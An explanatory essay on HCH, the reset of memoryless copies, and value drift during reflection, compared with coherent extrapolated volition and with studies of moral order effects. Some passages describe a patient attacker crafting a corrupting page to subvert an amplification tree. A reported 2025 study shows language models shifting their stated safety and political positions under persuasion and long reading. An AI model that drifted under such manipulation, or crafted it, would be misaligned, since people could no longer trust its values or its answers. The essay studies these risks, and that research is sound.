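# Memoryless copies in HCH and the drift of values during reflection

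## HCH, its copies, and the idea of value drift

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a proposed definition of a person's considered judgment, meaning what she would conclude about a question after thinking about it long and well. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), proposed it in 2016. Both the name and the definition are recursive. A human receives a question and may consult a machine before she answers. The machine answers any question exactly as she would if she had the machine to consult. In effect, she consults a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

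Christiano offered HCH as the best way he then knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", and he admitted that it had plenty of problems. The word "precisely" matters here. People often appeal to what someone would think "on reflection", but the phrase leaves open how long she reflects, who helps her, and what sort of person she has become by the end. HCH puts a procedure in place of the phrase. Write H(q, M) for the answer the human gives to question q when she may put questions to a machine M. HCH is then a machine for which

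HCH(q) = H(q, HCH), for every question q.

This definition is circular for some humans. If the human passes every question on unchanged and repeats the answer she gets, then H(q, M) is M(q), the equation becomes HCH(q) = HCH(q), and any answer satisfies it. The definition gives a single answer only if every chain of questions eventually ends with a copy who answers without help. The human can ensure this by asking only questions smaller than the one she was given, in which case the copies form a tree.

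The root copy sits at the top of the tree, and her answer is the output of HCH. The baseline is the human's mental state at one moment, with all her memories, beliefs and values. The reset is the rule that every copy starts from this baseline and remembers nothing of what other copies lived through. A copy's lifetime is the thinking time she gets before she must answer.

Copies that each live only one day past the baseline can do a great deal of thinking between them. If every copy above the bottom level asks ten sub-questions, a tree of ten levels holds 1,111,111,111 copies, who together think for about three million years.

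Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of ways to solve large tasks through many small pieces of human work, gives each worker only 15 minutes. Ought also points out that if waiting for answers used up a copy's time, the whole tree would have to finish within the root copy's lifetime, and there would be little point in consulting anyone. The cleanest assumption for theory is that answers come back instantly.

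### A small tree for a moral question

Suppose a woman called Ruth promised her mother six years ago never to move her into a care home. Her mother now has dementia, and Ruth, who nurses her alone, is exhausted. She wants to know whether the promise still binds her. The root copy of Ruth reads this question, divides it into three sub-questions, and sends each to a separate copy. Copy A finds hers too hard and divides it again. Dividing a question into sub-questions for other copies is called decomposition.

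| Copy | The question she reads | The answers she reads |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Does my promise to my mother still bind me? | Those of A, B and C |
| A | When does a change of circumstances weaken a promise? | Those of A1 and A2 |
| B | Would someone with advanced dementia do better with one tired carer at home or in a good care home? | None |
| C | How much of her own life does a daughter owe a parent who needs care? | None |
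| A1 | Does a promise bind less if neither person foresaw what it would cost to keep? | None |
| A2 | Who can release me from a promise if the person I made it to no longer understands the request? | None |

Each copy now sends its answer to the copy that asked. A1 writes that the promise binds less, but that she still owes the other person whatever that person wanted from it. A2 writes that nobody can release her, so she should ask what the other person would have said. Copy A reads both and tells the root copy in one sentence that an unforeseen cost weakens a promise without cancelling it, so she should find out what the other person cared about and secure that some other way. B thinks the care home would probably be better. C thinks a daughter owes a great deal, but not her health. The root copy reads all three answers and concludes that she may move her mother, and that the promise now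 obliges her to protect the daily company her mother feared losing.

Copy A has no idea what B and C concluded, or that they exist. The root copy never reads A1's words unless A quotes them. Perhaps A2 spent a miserable quarter of an hour picturing her mother unable to follow a simple request. If she did, nothing of that reaches anyone else except what she put into her answer. All the text that passes between copies, including any notes or stored documents, makes up the written record, and in this basic version the record is the only channel between them. (A variant, strong HCH, also lets a copy send follow-up messages to a copy she has already consulted.)

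A1 is still Ruth. She remembers the promise, the kitchen where she made it and the last six years, because all of that is part of the baseline, and she can probably guess why someone is asking. The reset removes only what happens after the start, so all six copies also have whatever biases, griefs and blind spots Ruth had at that moment.

HCH contrasts with a continuing deliberator, a single mind that reflects for a long time and keeps its memories. Ruth would be one if she thought about the matter herself for months, with each night's thoughts affecting the next night's.

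HCH matters for AI because a training method called imitative amplification aims at it. In this method, a human answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the pair, and the cycle repeats with the improved model (Hubinger, 2020, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*). With unlimited data, model size and training time, this process would produce HCH, so the method's safety depends on whether HCH's answers are trustworthy.

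Practice is far from that limit. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested a related training method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program in place of the human. They acknowledge that this does not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, and a moral question like Ruth's is surely one of those. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews related methods, in which AI critics or debating AI systems help a human judge, and reports promising but mixed results.

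### Drift, learning, order and path

Writers use "value drift" in more than one sense. On the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, it means any change in the values of a person or community, including welcome changes, since people may grow wiser. The entry there has the reader imagine a future self who has moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum, a change some people would want to prevent. The AI Alignment Forum's *Value Drift* applies the term to AI systems as well as people, and adds that the changes often go in directions nobody originally intended.

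Neither definition is quite enough for a question about HCH. Whether it is alarming that a future self votes differently depends on how the change came about, and perhaps on whether the new views are better. So it helps to reserve "value drift" for a cumulative change in values that the person has no good reason to endorse. For example, a nurse might start out patient with everyone but, after fifteen years of understaffed nights, come to believe that demanding patients deserve less care. She never heard an argument for this view. Each bad night changed her too little for her to notice.

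Moral learning is a change in values or moral judgment that improves them. Judging whether a change is an improvement requires a standard, which is easy to find in some cases. Suppose a man makes jokes about people who stammer until a colleague tells him how such jokes hurt her at school. He stops, and thinks he was wrong before. The standard here is knowledge of who gets hurt, and he now takes account of a harm he had missed. In harder cases, there is no obvious standard. The nurse might say, with as much conviction as the man, that she has learned what patients are really like. Telling the two kinds of change apart is a separate problem that these examples do not solve.

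An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by the order in which someone sees the same material. For example, a teacher marks an average essay right after a brilliant one and gives it a 6. If the same pile had been ordered so that she read it after a terrible one, she would have given it a 7.

A process is path dependent if the same starting point and the same material can lead it to end in different places, depending on the route it takes. Suppose two friends who agree about almost everything read the same dozen books on crime and punishment. One begins with the memoirs of victims, the other with the memoirs of prisoners. After reading all twelve, they disagree about prison, because each read the later books with suspicions she had picked up from the early ones. An order effect can produce path dependence, but it doesn't always. If the teacher goes through the whole pile again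 the next day and settles on the same mark whichever essay she read first, the order effect has disappeared.

"Order effect" and "path dependence" describe how a judgment came about, while "value drift" and "moral learning" also imply that the change was for the worse or the better. Two routes might lead to different conclusions that both improve on the starting point, which would be path dependence but perhaps not drift. Or every route might wear a person down in the same way, as fifteen years of night shifts might do to almost any nurse, which would be drift without path dependence. So a procedure that gave the same answer by every route could still involve drift.

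### The contrast with coherent extrapolated volition

Twelve years before Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tried to spell out what people would want after more thought. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes an aim for a very powerful AI. It starts with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want Fred's volition.

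Coherent extrapolated volition extends the idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wants they would have in common.

This is simple when the choice is between boxes. But Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code for a benevolent AI would follow from Fred's volition. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky concedes that versions of Fred whose histories split by quantum chance would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. This is very close to a worry about path dependence, though the Freds could differ in what they encounter as well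 as in the order they encounter it.

Yudkowsky calls these two problems "spread" and "distance." Spread is the degree to which a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable or random. Distance is how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky proposes that when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut itself down in an orderly way rather than guess. This limits the damage that an accidental route can do, but it does not make the Freds agree.

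He could not simply hold Fred's values fixed, because one of his stated aims is to include moral growth. People once regarded slavery as normal, and later generations may see some common practice today as equally bad. In his view, an extrapolation that ended before discovering that the practice was wrong would have ended too soon.

Yudkowsky's scheme adds the new knowledge to the extrapolated mind, which may end up far from where it began, while HCH spreads the knowledge over many minds, none of which changes much. If Fred were the human in HCH, with a lifetime of one day, no copy of him would go through the years of education. One copy would spend his day on what a computer is, another on which futures Fred's people would hate, and thousands more on fragments of those questions. The root copy would read a handful of summaries and write the reply, and he would still be a hunter-gatherer.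 Researchers dispute whether such a tree could do the work of the educated Fred. But unlike Yudkowsky's scheme, HCH would require someone with Fred's current values to approve whatever the tree produced.

The two also differ in how much contact a person has with others. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell, because people become kinder partly through contact with one another. A copy in basic HCH can consult only other copies of herself.

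HCH seems, then, to give up much of what Yudkowsky meant by growth in exchange for a mind at the top that has had almost no time to go astray. Whether this is a worthwhile trade-off depends on questions that little published work addresses directly: whether the reset keeps the accidents of a long reflection out of the answer, whether it also keeps out moral learning, and how much the answer still depends on how the copies happen to divide the question.

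## What the reset prevents and what it leaves open

Because of the reset, a copy works like a fixed rule for answering messages. Christiano makes this explicit in an earlier version of his definition, *Implementing our considered judgment*, where a person has a few days to answer a question and can consult an oracle. He holds everything constant except the question and the oracle's behaviour, so the same days repeat. If a copy of Ruth gets the same question twice, and the same replies to her own questions, she has the same thoughts in the same order and writes the same answer. Chance events in the brain might make her answers vary a little, but the odds of each answer would stay the same.

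This lets us describe the whole of HCH as a lookup table. Suppose every message is a text of less than 10 kilobytes. There are finitely many such texts, so an enormous table T could list every possible question with an answer beside it. Ruth sits in a room with one question and can look up anything in T. We write down her answer, return her to the baseline, and do the same for every other question. Her answers make up a second table, F(T). HCH is a table that this process leaves unchanged, so F(T) = T.

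The answers in the table don't depend on when a question arrives. The billionth copy to read a question is no more tired or cynical than the first. A continuing deliberator can't be described by such a table, because her answer also depends on what she has been through before she hears the question.

Christiano calls a table that survives this process a reflective equilibrium, meaning that further reflection leaves it unchanged. He points out that Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one such table if the answers may be random. The stability is in the set of answers, not necessarily in Ruth, who may be as changeable as anyone but never gets the time to change much.

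### A model of accumulated change

Let v(t) stand for a person's values after t inputs, where an input is anything she reads, hears or thinks that might change them. A continuing deliberator follows the rule

v(t+1) = v(t) + d(v(t), x(t)),

where x(t) is the input at step t and d is the change it causes. This change depends on v(t) as well as x(t), since the same book affects people differently depending on what they already care about. A copy follows the same rule, but she starts at v(0) and stops after k inputs, and the next copy starts at v(0) again.

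As a simplification, suppose that Ruth's values are a single number v, the weight she gives to keeping promises, on a scale where a change of 1 is enough to reverse her answer about the care home. If each input moves her by a random amount, as often up as down, with a standard deviation of 0.01, many of the steps cancel, and after n inputs she is typically 0.01 × √n from where she began. If each input instead pushes her by 0.001 in the same direction, as the nurse's bad nights did, nothing cancels, and after n inputs she has moved 0.001 × n. These figures are invented to show how differently the two kinds of change build up.

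| Kind of change | A copy after 20 inputs | A continuing deliberator after 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps of about 0.01 | 0.045 | 10 |
| Steady push of 0.001 | 0.02 | 1,000 |

The continuing deliberator ends up far beyond the point at which her answer reverses, while the copy stays well short of it. The reset reduces the steady push by a factor of 50,000 and the random steps by about 220. It also makes the push harder to notice, because the random steps hide it over 20 inputs and it matches their combined effect only after 100. Someone who studied individual copies might therefore never detect a bias that would reverse the continuing deliberator's answer.

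How much the reset helps depends on the person. Suppose that after every input Ruth also moves 1 percent of the way back to her original values, as people do when an exciting idea seems less exciting the next morning. The random steps then leave her about 0.07 from the baseline however long she reflects, and the steady push never takes her beyond 0.1. A copy, at about 0.04, is not much closer. Suppose instead that every displacement grows by 1 percent per input, as when someone who has begun to distrust a colleague reads each new fact as further proof. A displacement of 0.01 becomes 0.012 after 20 inputs and about 210 after 1,000. People probably do some of both, and experiments on order effects are one way to find out when early inputs keep their influence.

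The rule for v(t+1) also applies equally to good and bad changes, so a short lifetime limits moral learning inside a copy as strictly as it limits value drift.

This gives a designer a reason to keep lifetimes short, but not too short. Christiano admitted in *Implementing our considered judgment* that his answers would not be reasonable if he had only a few seconds for each. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he guessed that the ten-level tree of one-day copies could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity". He added that most people are less optimistic, and that the tree might need pointers, which are labels that let a copy refer to a text without reading it. The commenter cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to get fluent with calculus.

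### From one mind to the whole tree

The figures for a copy limit how far any one mind can drift, but not how far the tree's output can be from what Ruth would have said at the start.

In a hypothetical chain of 50 copies, each copy asks the next how much a daughter owes her mother, and the last answers alone. Every other copy trusts the answer she receives but, after 20 inputs on the subject, moves it 0.02 towards duty before passing it on. The chain's final answer is a full unit from the baseline, enough to reverse Ruth's decision, although no copy's own values moved by more than 0.02. A continuing deliberator under the same push would have moved just as far after the same 1,000 inputs. The reset achieves nothing in this chain because the change builds up in the text that the copies pass on.

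A wide tree accumulates much less error. The tree of 1,111,111,111 copies has only ten levels, so an answer passes through at most ten copies to reach the top. If each copy shifts the answer by 0.02, the output is off by 0.2. The copies take in about 22 billion inputs in total, and the same push per input would move a continuing deliberator who took in that many by 22 million units. So if copies only add a fixed shift to the answers they read, the error grows with the depth of the tree and hardly at all with the number of copies. This is an inference from the model, and it fails if a copy can exaggerate what she reads.

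Large numbers of copies also produce rare accidents. If the random displacements follow a bell curve, the most displaced of the 1.1 billion copies will have moved about 0.27, six times the typical figure. Ought points out that more calls to human workers mean a higher chance that one fails. If a worker in the middle of the tree gets something wrong and the people who use her answer aren't careful, the mistake can reach the top. Ought also worries about failures that no worker could have noticed, since each may act sensibly on what she sees while nobody sees the whole tree. As a remedy, it suggests a command that turns the tree into an object for copies to inspect, though they would also have to inspect it in small pieces.

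### How much force one input can have

All these numbers are based on the assumption that one input changes a person very little. If a single page could move Ruth by 5 units, it would make no difference whether she read 20 pages or a million.

Researchers have discussed an argument for safety that starts from the claim that almost no page of text a person might come across would corrupt her values within an hour. If each copy gets an hour and one such ordinary page, her values survive, so what she writes should be harmless to the next copy, whose values survive as well, and so on up to the root copy. The argument depends on short lifetimes, because the claim is believable for an hour of reading but not for a century.

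A copy of Ruth can keep her values and still write something harmful. With good intentions, she might have a philosophical epiphany that is false, find it thrilling, and explain it well. If the epiphany was a fluke, running the tree several times with small random variations and comparing the results may catch it. But if Ruth is naturally prone to fall for the argument behind it, the same mistake will appear in every run.

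Ordinary pages are safe partly because nobody wrote them to change Ruth in particular. Someone with a decent model of her and a crude search method might find a page that would change her. Once people have read the tree's answers, their later questions are also no longer independent of it. A patient attacker could ask a series of innocent-looking questions, use the replies to write a corrupting page, and submit that page as a question. Critics of the argument doubt that anyone can make it rigorous without a far better understanding of how philosophical reasoning works and when to trust it.

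Copies in a large tree receive unusual inputs even without an attacker. In the tree of ten levels, every answer the root copy reads depends on the work of 111,111,111 copies. Christiano warns in *Implementing our considered judgment* that an exhaustive search for a solution may find one that is very persuasive without being accurate. A tree that selects arguments by how well they convince a copy of Ruth will tend to deliver persuasive arguments, whether or not they are accurate.

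Christiano also considers an extreme case in which a text V leads anyone who reads it to answer any question with V. If V is the answer to every question in the lookup table, every copy reads V and writes V, so the table satisfies the definition. He thinks this is unlikely because a person can answer some questions directly and wouldn't reply to them with a complicated virus. There may also be no text with this power. He finds surprising and harmful answers more plausible when people use exhaustive searches or when questions depend on each other in a circle. When cousin_it asked about a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader, Christiano replied that ruling out a bad solution takes work, and that he wouldn't count on a method to find the right answer by magic.

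If sub-questions always get smaller, V cannot sustain itself in this way. The copies at the bottom read no answers, so one copy must write V unprompted before any other can repeat it. This rules out the strangest version of the problem, but an exhaustive search could still find V, or something weaker that spreads less reliably.

Christiano replies that the copies can check one another's reasoning in enormous detail. He compares this to computing on unreliable hardware, where what matters most is whether error correction introduces more errors than it fixes. If checkers fix 90 of every 100 errors and add 5, repeated checking soon leaves very few, but if they fix 5 and add 10, the errors accumulate. Christiano's intuition is that careful people would fix more errors than they add. This seems plausible for arithmetic, but it is less clear for a text that is dangerous because it persuades its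 readers, since the checkers could be persuaded too.

Ought describes a way round this, called meta-execution, in which copies decide what to do with a text while the text stays hidden behind pointers. One copy might see only that a sentence starts with a certain word, and another might see only a few letters of that word. A page that would overwhelm a copy who read it all may have no effect on copies who each see a fragment. But they still have to work out together whether the page's argument is sound, which is hard to do one word at a time.

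### Faults that every copy shares

If accidents affect copies independently, combining many answers removes most of their effect. This does not work for faults in the baseline. Let v* be the values Ruth would have without such a fault, e the size of the fault, and n(i) the random change that copy i undergoes during her lifetime. The values of copy i are then

v(i) = v* + e + n(i).

Suppose that the random part, n(i), is typically 0.045 and the fault, e, is 0.5. Averaging over 10,000 copies reduces the random part to about 0.00045 but leaves the fault at 0.5, so more copies make the average more precise without bringing it closer to v*.

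A fault of this kind might be a prejudice Ruth has had for thirty years or just a bad mood. Suppose the baseline was taken after a sleepless night and a quarrel with her sister, so that every copy starts out angry. The reset then does harm, because it preserves anger that would otherwise have faded. If the anger fades by 1 percent with each input, a copy who lives for 20 inputs still has 82 percent of it when she writes her answer. A continuing deliberator would have lost half of it after 69 inputs and nearly all of it after 1,000.

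Taking baselines on several mornings and comparing the answers should deal with moods, but a prejudice Ruth has held for thirty years will affect every baseline. So will anything about the experiment that affects how people think. A copy who knows that she is one of a billion and that her part in the work ends tonight may not reason as Ruth would at home, and the situation might push every copy's reasoning in the same direction.

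How well the copies reflect depends heavily on the person they start from. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano says that a 4-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies of the child took part. He hopes that adults are past some threshold, since an adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and can make use of the answer within a few days. If he is right, the baseline can have faults, as long as it is good enough for the copies to find them and allow for them.

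Ruth could do some of this. The root copy might ask another copy to list the ways an exhausted carer deceives herself, then check the other answers against that list. This works for faults she can imagine having. But suppose she has a brother, and she has always assumed that caring for parents is a daughter's job. None of her sub-questions mentioned him. Even a billion copies might never ask why he isn't doing half the work, because they all share her assumption.

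### The root copy and the problem of waiting

The argument for the reset also assumes that the root copy stays close to the baseline. Her answer is the final output, and she changes as she reads. She reads only ten answers, but they are probably the most forceful texts in the tree, and their order may also affect her.

Ruth can accept many of the tree's conclusions without changing at all. If the tree discovers that people with advanced dementia do well in small care homes, she can act on that with the values she already has. The problem arises when the tree reaches a conclusion about the values themselves. Suppose it finds a long argument that a promise to a parent is never binding. If she stays close to the baseline, she may well reject the argument, whether or not it is sound. If the argument persuades her, her values have changed a great deal in an afternoon, and the reset has not prevented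 it. Asking another copy to decide for her would not help, because that copy would have to read the same argument.

Christiano sees a related tension in the AI systems that would approximate HCH. He writes that "the more guarded the human, the less capable the system", although a system with a more guarded human is also more likely to reflect that human's interests. He leaves open whether a prudent person can have a system that is both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

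The root copy also waits the longest, which matters when real people play the copies. Rafael Harth notes in a comment on Christiano's post that instant answers amount to freezing time for a person whenever she consults the copies below her. Software that imitates a person could pause between steps, but a real person would keep thinking.

Ought lists three options. The simplest is to stop the worker's clock while she waits for answers. Suppose that every worker has 15 minutes of her own and asks three sub-questions one after another, with four levels of workers below the top one. The top worker's 15 minutes are then spread over about 30 hours. In that time she will sleep, talk to her family and brood about the question, and none of it will count toward her 15 minutes. Ought objects that this gives her extra time to think and so breaks one of the project's main constraints. Stopping the clock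 also brings back some of the accumulated change that the short lifetime was supposed to prevent.

The worker could also write a simple program in advance that combines the answers when they arrive. Ruth might write, "Move her if the care home is better for her and I can keep the promise another way." Since Ruth never reads the answers, they cannot change her, but she also cannot respond to anything she didn't foresee, such as a reply that her question rests on a mistake.

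Ought prefers to stop the clock at each sub-question and have a different worker continue from there. This loses any thoughts the earlier worker had not written down, which Ought considers probably acceptable if workers can leave notes. For value drift, it is an even stricter reset, since nobody works on the question for more than one stretch. But the root copy is then a series of different people, who no longer share a baseline and know one another's thinking only from the notes.

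## How the order of reflection changes values in one continuing mind

The value of the reset depends on how easily a continuing deliberator goes astray. If Ruth would come to the same view of her promise however her reflection went, the reset would protect her from much less. One way to test this is to see whether people reach different conclusions when they consider the same material in a different order.

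In the model of accumulated change, each input x moves Ruth's values v by an amount d(v, x). If this amount depended only on the input, order would make no difference. An article that moves her by +0.3 and another that moves her by −0.2 would move her by +0.1 in total, whichever she read first. Mathematicians say such changes commute. Order can matter only because d also depends on v, so the first article affects how she responds to the second.

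### Two rules that make order matter

Let v now measure how strongly Ruth leans towards keeping her mother at home. It is positive if she favours home, negative if she favours the care home, and 0 if she is undecided. She starts at 0 and reads two equally good arguments, A for home and B for the care home.

Suppose first that each argument moves her halfway to the extreme view it supports, which is +1 for A and −1 for B. If she reads A first, she moves from 0 to 0.5, and B then moves her to −0.25. If she reads B first, she ends at +0.25, so under this rule she ends up on the side of the argument she read last.

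Suppose instead that an argument moves her by a full unit if she is undecided or already leans its way, and by half a unit if it goes against her current view. If she reads A first, she moves to 1, and B then brings her back only to 0.5. If she reads B first, she ends at −0.5. Under this rule, her final view favors the argument she read first.

| Rule | A then B | B then A | Ten rounds of A then B | Ten rounds of B then A |
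|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each argument moves her halfway to its own extreme | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Arguments against her current view count half | +0.5 | −0.5 | +5 | −5 |

Both rules are invented, but they show that more reflection can either help or harm. Under the halfway rule, the early rounds soon have little effect on Ruth's view, and she might notice that it swings with whatever she has just read and settle somewhere in the middle. Under the half-weight rule, rereading only entrenches her view. Once she is at +0.5, reading both arguments again takes her to +1, whichever she reads first.

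The half-weight rule can also lead her to favour the weaker case even after she has read every argument. Suppose there are three arguments for home and two for the care home, all equally strong. She can read them in ten orders, if we treat arguments for the same side as interchangeable. Seven orders leave her in favour of home and three in favour of the care home.

A person who updates her factual beliefs by the rules of probability avoids this problem. Suppose Ruth starts with even odds that her mother would be happier in a care home. One finding triples the odds and another halves them, so she ends at 1.5 to 1 in either order, as long as she judges the second finding in light of the first. (Sometimes the order is itself evidence, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile.) But there is no agreed rule of this kind for how much an argument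 should change what she cares about.

### Philosophers and the trolley problem

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether people's moral judgments depend on the order in which they consider dilemmas. They gave dilemmas in varying order to professional philosophers, academics in other fields, and people outside universities. Two of the dilemmas were versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway vehicle onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the vehicle's path.

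In all three groups, people were more likely to judge the two acts morally equivalent if they read Push first.

| Group in the 2012 study | Rated the acts equally, Switch first | Rated the acts equally, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who work on ethics | 50% | 75% |

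This is probably because people feel more sure about Push. People who have just condemned the pushing tend to judge the switch harshly too, to be consistent, but those who have just approved of the switch still think that pushing a person is worse.

According to the psychology paper *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), this lopsidedness is general. Only judgments of normally acceptable acts shift, and only when an act that people find unacceptable comes immediately before. If such shifts lasted, a long series of mixed cases would make people steadily more condemning in almost any order, so the change would have little path dependence. But because the shift occurs only immediately after an unacceptable act, it may be gone a few cases later.

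Before 2012, nearly all experiments of this kind used people without philosophical training. Some philosophers therefore argued that the results did not apply to experts, which is known as the expertise defense. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, this defense always risked being only temporary, because researchers could easily run the same tests on philosophers. The 2012 study tested philosophers and found order effects of similar size in every group.

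Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave experts a better chance to avoid order effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. In Drop, a lever drops a person into the vehicle's path. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each answer and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

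The average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so reading one earlier paragraph moved it from slightly good to slightly bad. This is a fairly large difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Push and Drop shifted by only 0.18 and 0.31 standard deviations, and seemed slightly less bad after Switch. These smaller shifts count against the claim that order affects only acceptable acts. Participants rated Push and Switch equally 24 percent of the time when Switch came first and 45 percent when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46 and 70 percent.

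Expertise in ethics didn't reduce the effect of order. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases equally when Switch came first, compared with 56 percent when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the shares were 42 and 52 percent. There were only about a hundred specialists, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so this doesn't show that order affects specialists more. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were affected about as much as the rest.

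Reflection didn't noticeably reduce the effect of order either, although it did change people's answers. Participants in the reflection group took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two cases equally (39 percent did, against 54 percent).

The participants also chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among philosophers, 79 percent took the risk when the options were worded in terms of how many people would die, and 32 percent did when the same options were worded in terms of how many would be saved. After participants had seen a similar problem with the opposite wording, their choices moved closer to an even split, so the earlier case partly cancelled the bias.

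### What the critics dispute

The most natural objection is that the participants might have learned something. If a person considering Push notices that the one man on the sidetrack also has a life to lose, she has a reason to think worse of Switch. The experimenters doubt that experts learned enough from such a short questionnaire to justify a change. But the objection shows why the timing of the question matters, since a judgment made halfway through reflects only part of the material.

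After judging all the cases, participants in the 2012 study answered a question of the second kind, about the doctrine of double effect. This is the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Among the philosophers, 62 percent of those who had read Switch first endorsed the principle, compared with 46 percent of those who had read Push first. They seemed to adopt whichever principle fitted the judgments they had just made.

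This result matters most for value drift, because a principle guides many later judgments, but it is also the least secure. In the larger study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62 percent when it came second, a difference well within chance. The non-philosophers shifted in the opposite direction from the prediction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have no explanation for this, though they suggest that changes to the questionnaire, such as the added disaster problems, may have mattered. It is therefore safe to say that order affects people's judgments of cases, but much less certain that it affects the principles they take away.

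Another criticism is that order should not affect philosophers who remember their earlier answers. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years should give her usual answer whichever of two paragraphs she reads first, so perhaps the people who shifted had never settled on a view. The larger study asked participants whether their views were stable, and those who said yes shifted just as much. But critics doubt that such answers identify the right people, because few professionals like to describe their own opinions as unstable.

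The 21-point gap in the group averages for Push and Switch means that order decided the answer for at least about a fifth of the participants, but the rest might have given the same answer either way. Ruth might be one of the people whom order doesn't affect, although the study suggests that she couldn't find this out by asking herself.

### Language models that carry a growing context

A language model allows a cleaner comparison than a person does. The text in a model's context window, meaning everything it can currently read, affects its answers but does not change its parameters, so a new conversation with no stored memory returns the model to its starting point. Researchers can therefore ask a question, add other material to the context, ask again, and then reset the model. This is close to having a continuing deliberator and a reset copy of the same mind.

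*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with several models from that year. In some tests, two models debated a safety question or a moral dilemma for up to ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read long political texts or researched political and historical figures, without anyone trying to change its opinion. The figures below give the share of stated positions that changed.

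| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Long reading | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The debate and persuasion figures probably overstate how easily these models change their positions in general, because the researchers chose safety questions on which models already disagreed, with one answering and another refusing. The reading results are closer to ordinary reflection. They show smaller but still substantial changes, up to 27.2 percent for Grok 4, mostly towards the political side of the text the model had read.

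Geng and colleagues also tested whether a model's actions changed by giving it tools whose use implied a position. In the persuasion tests with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the stated opinions changed within the first few rounds, while the actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Someone who checked only the stated opinions might have concluded too early that the change was over. Reading more of the conservative texts also led to more change, while with the progressive texts a change usually came early or not at all.

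To test whether the models changed their answers because of reasons they had read, the researchers removed the sentences most relevant to each political question and tested two models again. With the full conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer 90 percent of the time on the selected questions. With the 50 most relevant sentences removed, it still did so 83.3 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the general framing of a long text causes much of the change. If they are right, some of the change looks like drift, since the tone of 80,000 words on other subjects is a poor reason to change one's mind about gun control.

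The evidence for that conclusion is thin, however. This test used three texts on each side and ten questions, so a single changed answer could move a figure by about 3 points. When Grok 4 read only the 50 most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, it changed 90 percent of the time, as it did with the full texts. For that model and those texts, either the relevant sentences or the rest seem to have been enough on their own.

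The study measured the models' answers immediately after the task, so it doesn't show whether the changes would fade or grow with further use. It also didn't give any model the same texts in two different orders. It shows that accumulated text can change a model's positions, which is necessary but not sufficient for path dependence in such a system.

### From one session to years of reflection

The experiments with people have a similar limit. Participants spent about a minute on each case, and nobody asked them again a month later. Critics argue that two short dilemmas are unlikely to change a professional philosopher's beliefs for long, and defenders of the experiments agree. The defenders worry that a philosopher's judgments are unstable, so that she might lean one way today and the other way next week.

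This instability may do little harm to a continuing mind. If Ruth condemns the switch on Monday because she has just read about the pushing, and takes a milder view on Thursday, she can compare the two judgments and ask which she trusts, because she remembers both. A long reflection also gives her time to sleep, reread and hear from people who disagree with her.

But years of reflection can also magnify an early accident, because people choose much of what they read and whom they talk to. Suppose Ruth happens to begin with a memoir by a woman who regrets putting her father in a home. It moves her a little, so she joins an online group for people who nurse their parents themselves. After that, she hears mostly from people who chose to do this. After two years, she believes that good daughters don't use care homes. If she had begun with a memoir by a carer whose health collapsed, she might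 have joined a different group. An experiment that gives everyone the same two paragraphs can't detect this effect, because the order of Ruth's first readings changed what she went on to read and hear.

So the danger to a continuing deliberator may be larger or smaller than the experiments suggest. The experiments apply more directly to a single copy in HCH, because a copy who reads two answers and then writes her own is in much the same position as a participant who reads two dilemmas. The reset doesn't prevent order effects within her lifetime, and how someone divides the question may determine which answer she reads first.

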